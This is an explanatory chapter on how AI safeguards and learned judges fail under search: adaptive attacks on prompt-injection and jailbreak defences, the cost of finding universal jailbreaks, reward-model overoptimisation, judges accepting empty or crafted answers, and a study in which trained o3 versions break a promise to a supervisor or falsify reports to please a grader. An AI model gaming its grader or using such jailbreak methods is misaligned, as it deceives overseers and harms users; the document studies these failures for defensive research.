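A low success rate for fixed attacks is a poor guide to what a search would find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences, choosing an attack to suit each one. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, inputs that make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, so that it acts against its user.

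The most direct comparison used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office tasks with tools while reading text that may contain hidden instructions. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For a third defence, MetaSecAlign, the reported success rate of the fixed attacks was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%.

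| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
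| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate model | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret key | every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The rates show that the original tests had missed most of what a search could find, but they come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best. Three of the defences involved training a model on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this with training an image classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures, which gives little protection against new alterations.

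The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions anyway. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about it, and 95% of the time when it had information about how MELON worked.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. Their percentages therefore don't measure how hard an ordinary attacker would have to work.

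### Searching through text

The automated and human attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the model's responses, keeps the most promising inputs and uses them to propose better ones. Attacks on image classifiers rely mostly on the gradient to find better inputs, but the gradient is much less useful for text.

Gradient attacks are harder to use on text than on images because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a small amount. The attack calculates a change to the lists of numbers that the model uses to represent words, but the result usually doesn't match any real word. It then has to substitute a real word, which may have quite a different effect. The best-known attack of this kind makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it against just one of the twelve defences and generally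 recommend methods that work on the text directly.

They used two such methods. The first was based on reinforcement learning. A language model proposed an attack, received the response and a score, and tried again, up to five times in a session. Training then made the attacking model more likely to produce the kinds of attacks that had scored well. Against Data Sentinel, this attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked and refined them quickly. A test that stopped early would have made the defence look strong.

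The second method was an evolutionary search, similar to the one that produced fooling images for AlexNet. It kept a varied pool of earlier attempts and used a language model to rewrite them. Another language model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not have shown which failed attempts came closest to succeeding.

These ratings can steer the search towards attacks that don't work. In one experiment, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, without defeating the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

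People are still very good at this kind of search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset of the scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded 100%. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical contestant would have done better than the program. But a defence can evidently withstand a good automated search and still have failures that people can find.

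Text also has no agreed measure of how close two inputs are, comparable to the limit on how much each brightness value in a photograph may change. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Testers therefore usually put no limit on the wording and check only whether the attacker got what they wanted. As a result, language models have no standard equivalent of robust accuracy, and nobody can say how far a refused request is from the nearest failure. Even without a limit on wording, many of the successful injections looked like ordinary messages, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter could not catch them without blocking many more harmless messages.

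### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading companies by trying to break them. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. A universal jailbreak is much like filter B's odd string, since one technique turns many refusals into answers.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its staff had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But universal jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. The time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. A publicly known attack worked on the first system, but the second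 required a new one.

In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), team leader Xander Davies gives some reasons for caution about this trend. He calls time a "pretty rough metric" and attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. That investment is uneven. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies also expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

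An attack from his own team soon supported that prediction. It targeted Constitutional Classifiers, an Anthropic defence in which separate models screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking it and found only one fully successful jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes an automated search that found a universal jailbreak for about $330. The search made 660,000 queries and learned from each only whether the classifier had blocked it.

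This jailbreak raised the average score for specific technical detail from 0% to 25.5% in answers to harmful questions that the search had not used. Simple changes to the prompts raised the average to 68%. A similar search cost about $210 and defeated the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. Random search failed completely even against basic classifiers, much as random changes rarely fool an image classifier.

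The low price does not include the months spent developing the method. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, most of whom could not carry out an attack of this kind.

Later results in 2026 vary widely between systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies and his colleagues had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In June, SC Media reported the results of a public bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find flaws, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked for a specific task.

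That is a strong result. But Constitutional Classifiers had also withstood human attackers for a long time before the automated search succeeded, and that search made more than six times as many queries as the bounty had attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried automated attacks on Fable 5 and an earlier Anthropic model with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the study found more remaining failures on individual requests than one would expect from the overall figures.

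### What effort measures

Reporting how many attempts an attacker needs, instead of a pass rate, changes which differences look important. If each attempt has an independent chance $q$ of success, the expected number of attempts to the first success is $1/q$. At GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate of 1.4%, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average. Halving the success rate to 0.7% would double that number, but would raise the pass rate only from 98.6% to 99.3%. Real attempts aren't independent, however. Some attacks never work on a given model, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed in far fewer than $1/q$ attempts.

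In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models with combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated that finding a universal combination cost $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

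The effort depends on the attacker as well as the model. Of 500 combinations that an experienced attacker put together by hand, 385 (77%) worked universally on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of random combinations. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so Timm and colleagues recommend using them to compare models rather than as actual prices.

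Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. By the rule of three, a random sample of 1,000 combinations with no successes can't rule out that 0.3% of all combinations work, which would be at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues therefore present their test as a minimum standard for a secure model, and say that passing it doesn't guarantee security.

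The measured effort needed to break a model is an upper bound on the effort actually required, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Breaking Constitutional Classifiers took thousands of hours of human work until someone developed a better search, which took a few hundred dollars of queries.

The effort needed to find the first failure is also a poor predictor of the effort needed to produce the second. Once an attacker has published a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it in minutes, as the institute's expert did with the first of the two systems. A pass rate doesn't measure this either, because it counts each harmful answer separately even when one technique could produce thousands of them.

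People have to agree on what counts as a failure before they can measure the effort of finding one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading the severity of jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Under such a system, a jailbreak that produces one rude answer would get a lower rating than one that reliably produces weapons advice.

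### Making a failure costly to use

Defenders who accept that a determined search will find failures can still try to make those failures hard to find and exploit. They usually use several layers of protection. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to detect misuse, and later checks usage records for abuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two layers, an output classifier and an input classifier that can block attempts to get around it.

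Safeguards around a model can make up for the model's own failures to refuse. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, while the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol when they attacked the complete service, including its outer safeguards. The two tests used different attacks, but the service's classifiers probably stopped many attempts that the model alone would not have refused.

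A search can get past several layers of defence more easily than their separate miss rates suggest, because it can look for inputs that defeat every layer at once or defeat the layers one at a time. If three layers each missed 1% of attacks independently, only one attack in a million would get past all three. But if an attacker can deal with each layer separately, the total effort is the sum of the efforts needed for each layer, not their product. In the attack on Constitutional Classifiers, the institute's staff overcame the chatbot's refusals with a basic jailbreak that people had already found, and needed the automated search only for the classifier. Nasr and colleagues also got past several detectors used together, although they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

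A company that runs its own model can also repair it after an attack. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then runs new automated attacks to look for others, because a repair may stop one form of an attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts, so they rewrote the public techniques, and many of the new versions worked. Some developers don't block even the known prompts. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

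Account bans are particularly effective against searches that need many attempts. The UK AI Security Institute ran its automated search on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If a company closed each account after 100 blocked messages and blocked half of the 660,000 queries in such a search, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many messages, because a classifier that judges each message separately can't detect a search. An attacker who already has a working jailbreak needs far fewer messages, so bans do more to prevent attackers from finding a failure than from using it later.

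Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic decided that Fable 5 should refuse many tasks that security professionals do every day, such as testing whether they can break into a client's network, because the model can't reliably identify who has permission. Anthropic plans to keep this restriction until it can limit access to people it trusts. OpenAI instead is more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk.

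None of these measures works well for a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own computers, switch off the filters and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer cannot ban them or fix their copies. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach models with weak safeguards or none. It expects strong safeguards on the leading systems to delay misuse, giving governments and companies time to prepare before those abilities become cheap and widely available. Some call this period an "adaptation buffer".

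## What happens when a learned judge is used to choose or train outputs?

A learned judge is a model that scores outputs in place of a person. Whenever developers use one to decide which outputs to keep or reinforce, they are in effect searching for its errors, even if no attacker is involved.

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. A chatbot writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model agrees with people about every answer except one kind of bad answer, which it scores above all others. If 1 in 10,000 of the chatbot's answers are of this kind, the probability that at least one of the $n$ answers is, and that the user therefore gets a bad answer, is $1-(1-0.0001)^n$.

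| Candidates per prompt | Chance that the user gets a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

The judge's agreement score is 99.99% in every row because neither the judge nor the chatbot has changed. A test on 1,000 random answers would miss the error about 90% of the time. One bad answer in the test would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points, but if that answer appeared in best-of-1,000 sampling, it would be the only one the user sees.

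An agreement score also treats overrating and underrating an answer as equal errors. If the judge underrates a good answer, selection usually finds another good one, so little is lost. But overrating a bad answer makes that answer more likely to be selected.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the judge scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The next round starts from the adjusted chatbot, so an overrated answer that was rare at first can become common. If each round doubled its odds, an answer that started at 1 in 10,000 would make up more than half of the answers after 14 rounds.

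### The rise and fall of true quality

In practice a judge makes many small errors as well as a few large ones, so the effect of optimising against it has to be measured. Doing this with human raters would take a huge number of labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. Gao and colleagues used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

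The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Someone who saw only the proxy score would have thought the language model was still improving.

To describe the curves, they needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after optimisation, then

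$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the optimised model more often gives answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n sampling it is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so its square root, $d$, is about 1.4 for 16 candidates, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000.

With the starting score set to zero, the gold score $R$ closely followed these formulas:

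$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how quickly true quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, quality would peak at $d=2.5$, or about 1,400 candidates, and adding more would make the chosen answer worse on average.

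Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, both the improvement and the decline required a much larger KL divergence than with best-of-n. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the true score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

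### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the judge's scores can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Choosing a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances:

$$\text{true gain}=\text{proxy gain}\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

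If the two variances are equal, only half of the apparent gain is real, but more optimisation never makes the answers worse.

True quality falls only if the judge's errors get worse as optimisation moves away from the answers the judge learned from. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds. They think errors of this kind account for most of the decline.

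A developer can collect fresh comparisons from the optimised model and train a new judge on them. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into $k$ stages, with a new judge for each, adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the final true score. Going from one judge to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

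The experiment leaves out an important source of error, mistakes in the gold model itself, because that model defined what counted as good. With human raters, optimisation can also exploit the difference between what raters choose and what they actually want, so the decline might start earlier.

### What later experiments added

Some newer training methods, called direct alignment algorithms, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Overoptimisation occurs with these methods too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews this research,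 reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of human preference data can support. They proved that, in a simplified model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with. More data raises this ceiling only slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, raises it by about 41%.

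They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, picking the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. Growth in proportion to $\ln M$ itself fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than exactly what shape it follows. The trend also held when noise flipped about a third of the labels.

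These formulas describe average quality, and Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that quality is normally distributed. Neither is designed for a judge that is accurate on almost every answer but badly wrong about one rare, disastrous answer.

### How a small average error permits a large loss

Let $r(y)$ be the true value of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\hat r(y)$ be the judge's score. The judge's average error on its training distribution $D$ is $\epsilon=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}|\hat r(y)-r(y)|$. After optimisation, the important quantity is the regret, which is the true value of the best available answer minus the true value of the answer that the judge scores highest.

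Suppose that a customer-service chatbot has three possible replies to a question.

| Reply | Share of training data | True value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 49.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful | 0.01% | 0 | 2 |

The judge is exactly right about the two common replies and wrong by 2 about the rare, harmful one, so its average error is 0.0002. A chatbot fully optimised against this judge always gives the harmful reply, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

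A stricter limit on the average error doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a judge can meet any such limit, however small, and still score a worthless answer highest if that answer is rare enough in the training data. Such a judge is possible, but ordinary training may not produce one, since a network that has learned from many similar answers may well score the rare one sensibly.

The problem is also hard to avoid by choosing a better proxy. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected reward can never lower the expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues showing that, apart from trivial cases, this requires the two rewards to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. That is a far stronger requirement than agreement on most pairs of answers, which is all that pairwise accuracy measures.

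### When a guarantee returns

One way to guarantee a limit on regret is to have the training data cover every possible answer. If each answer has a probability of at least $m$ under $D$, a large error on any of them would raise the average error $\epsilon$, and the regret is at most $\epsilon/m$. In the example, $m$ is 0.0001, so an average error below 0.00001 would keep the regret below 0.1.

That is achievable for three replies but not for free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ different strings of 20 tokens, so at least one of them has a probability of $10^{-94}$ or less, and the average error would have to be too small to measure.

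Limiting the optimisation gives a more practical guarantee. Best-of-$n$ sampling can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely as before. If the candidates come from the distribution on which the judge's average error is $\epsilon$, its average error on the chosen answers is therefore at most $n\epsilon$. For the judge in the example, this bound is 0.0032 with 16 candidates and 0.2 with 1,000. Using a good judge to choose among a few candidates is therefore fairly safe.

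A developer can also make the judge pessimistic by lowering its score for answers unlike those in the training data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Zhu and colleagues about linear reward models. It shows that optimising against the best-fitting reward model can fail, but that a pessimistic version succeeds if the data covers the relevant answers well enough. The developer still has to identify which answers are unfamiliar, and an overrated answer can look ordinary.

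### What a penalty for changing the model can fix

In reinforcement learning, developers usually discourage the chatbot from moving too far from its original behaviour. They subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises $\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its score:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}.$$

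Suppose the chatbot originally gave the three replies in the proportions shown in the table. With $\lambda=0.1$, it would now give the harmful reply 81% of the time. If the judge had scored that reply 1.1 instead of 2, the figure would be 0.05%. The penalty therefore works well against a rare answer that the judge slightly overrates, but poorly against one it overrates a lot. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't limit how high the judge can score an answer that isn't in the data.

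With a stronger penalty ($\lambda=0.2$), the frequency of the harmful reply falls to 2.7%, but the chatbot also improves less in other ways and gives the vague reply 7% of the time.

The penalty also rises slowly as failures become rarer. If a chatbot always gives an answer that originally had probability $p$, its KL divergence from the original model is $\ln(1/p)$. This is 9.2 for an answer that used to occur once in 10,000 times and 20.7 for one that used to occur once in a billion, so an answer 100,000 times rarer has a penalty little more than twice as large. Because the penalty is usually an average over prompts, a chatbot that switches to the once-in-10,000 answer on only 1% of prompts has a penalty of about 0.09.

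Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It raised the proxy score at any given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows when to stop, but finding the peak in true quality requires a measure of it that is independent of the proxy.

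### Judges that accept almost nothing as an answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a severe case by accident. They were training a model to answer questions, with a language model as the judge. The judge received the question, the response and a correct reference answer, and decided whether the response matched the reference. During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

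Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten such strings, including a single blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in other languages. None of the strings contains an answer, so a judge should reject them every time. The researchers also measured each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst string and test set |
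|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Multi-sub RM, a judge trained specially for this kind of task, differ by only 0.03 in agreement, but one accepts empty answers about 60 times as often as the other. The agreement test couldn't reveal this because its responses were a model's ordinary attempts to answer the questions. A model hardly ever writes only "Solution" until training against the judge rewards it.

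Zhao and colleagues trained a repaired judge, Master-RM-7B, by adding 20,000 examples labelled as wrong to 160,000 ordinary ones. Each added example was the first sentence of a model-written solution. None of the ten test strings was among them, so the judge also improved on strings it had not been trained on. But the test covered only those ten strings, and a search against the repaired judge might find others that it accepts. An earlier search for phrases similar to the known ones had already found "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted as the answer to 16.1% of one set of school mathematics problems.

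Other remedies were less dependable. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the acceptance rate on some test sets and raised it on others. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on the school mathematics problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Hiding the question from the judge reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the same problems from 87.6% to zero, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

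### A constant answer at the top of the rankings

An intentional search can find a single text that a learned judge scores highly whatever the instruction. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that gives the same reply to every instruction. They entered it in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The null model won 86.5% of the comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot at the time.

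By the usual measures, GPT-4 was a good judge for this purpose. It agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for individual annotators, and its ranking of chatbots correlated with the human ranking at 0.97.

Simple attempts to flatter or instruct the judge failed, with win rates below 1%. The successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. It contained a fake question and fake empty answers, so that the judge compared those instead of the real ones. This handwritten version had a win rate of 76.8%. Zheng and colleagues then added a string of odd characters to the front and improved the string by random search, keeping the changes that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. They ran the search on ten instructions from another source, so the result didn't depend on seeing the benchmark's questions.

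Random search raised the handwritten reply's win rate from 2.9% to 95.4% when Llama-3-8B was the judge, and from 0.4% to 95.1% when Llama-3-70B was. Testing these two open judges with the handwritten reply alone would have made them look safe. Llama-3-70B agreed with people 68.8% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4.

A person would notice this reply at once, and a benchmark could ban it. But a filter for improbable text did not catch the handwritten version, and Zheng and colleagues point out that someone trying to cheat could add such text to a real answer or use a language model to write something less conspicuous.

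### Looking for the errors before training does

Developers would rather find a judge's errors before a chatbot learns to exploit them. Starting with the fixed edits in reWordBench, a test by Wu and colleagues, takes little effort. The 28 kinds of edit, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors and putting quotation marks around the text, should not change which answer is better. Of seven leading reward models, the one that scored highest on the original benchmark lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. The original benchmark therefore overstated how good the models were and was an unreliable guide to which was best.

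Adv-RM, the search by Bukharin and colleagues, adapts to its target by looking for responses that the target reward model scores highly and other reward models do not. It treats this disagreement as a sign that the target is wrong, so nobody has to label each response. Adding these responses to the reward model's training data made later chatbot training more stable and improved its results. The whole process takes about three times as much computation as standard training. The search can also miss responses that all the reward models overrate, which is a real possibility if they learned from similar data.

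Adv-RM searches only for responses in natural language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) removes that restriction with a search called TOMPA, which can produce unreadable strings. TOMPA needs only the target reward model's score, with no other reward models for comparison.

Whether a judge's benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the chatbot trained with it seems to depend on which judges are compared. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that judges with the same error on held-out comparisons held up about equally well under optimisation, whether that error came from the judge's size or from the amount of training data. All of their judges had the same design and training method.

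Wu and colleagues compared a reward model that had ordinary training with one that also learned to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. The paraphrase-trained model was less accurate in all four categories of the original benchmark (for example, 90.5% against 93.6% on ordinary chat), but more accurate in three of the four on the edited version. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, or supplied such answers for further training, the paraphrase-trained one consistently led to better results, winning up to 59% of direct comparisons. Another language model judged those comparisons, so they are not conclusive, but a developer who picked the reward model with the higher score on the original benchmark would probably have ended up with the worse chatbot.

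### Models that come to aim at the grader

In all these cases, the optimised model could have found the judge's errors by trial and error. Gao and colleagues did not think their language models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for signs of this in OpenAI's o3, a model that learned to reason through extensive reinforcement learning. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers behaves identically to one that follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore invented documents in which the two conflict. They took versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained one copy of each version on thousands of documents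 in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
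|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the documents said about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. In some cases the model noted in its written reasoning that the leadership wanted honesty, predicted that the grader would run the unit tests, and decided to break the promise.

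Højmark and colleagues also used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in program code. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the tendency to follow the grader over users, the company's leadership or the law rose during training. The results changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two of those other authorities, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two. The versions tested had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave.

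Training that rewards cheating on tests appears to strengthen a model's tendency to adopt the code style its grader prefers. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards that style rose from 33 percentage points before such training to 86 in a version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

This tendency is a particular problem for static evaluation. A model that recognises what a safety test rewards can score well for that reason alone, and more questions of the same kind will not distinguish it from a model that would behave the same way with no grader present. Retraining the test-recognising model on its mistakes may not help either, because it may learn only what the grader rewards in those cases.

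<!-- Note for the editor: the researcher's note says the page for "The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions" was refused as not to be used, and that you still had to confirm whether the authors' summary post may be used. No confirmation was included, so this section uses neither and does not name the paper; the argument about average error and regret is worked out from elementary mathematics instead. REFORM is left out because none of the pages covers it. -->

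## Do more capable systems have fewer failures to find?

We might expect a more accurate model to be harder to break, because it makes fewer errors on its test distribution and a perfect model would have no errors to find. If attackers could only guess at random, a model with a tenth of the failure rate would take ten times as long to break, on average.

A directed search weakens this link. On the concentric spheres, making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubled the largest possible average distance to the nearest error, and further training could lower the average loss while the worst-case loss rose. But those were small networks on an artificial task, and a far more capable system might have learned its task so well that no silly errors remain. The board game Go is a good test of this because the best programs are much stronger than any person, and every game has a clear winner,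 so noisy human labels can't confuse the result.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

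This opponent trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers therefore needed to run KataGo on any position, but they didn't need access to its weights. An opponent that loses every game learns slowly, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo look further ahead.

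The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 games it played. So Wang and colleagues trained another opponent against KataGo with the rule in place.

The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which already makes it much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than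 an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

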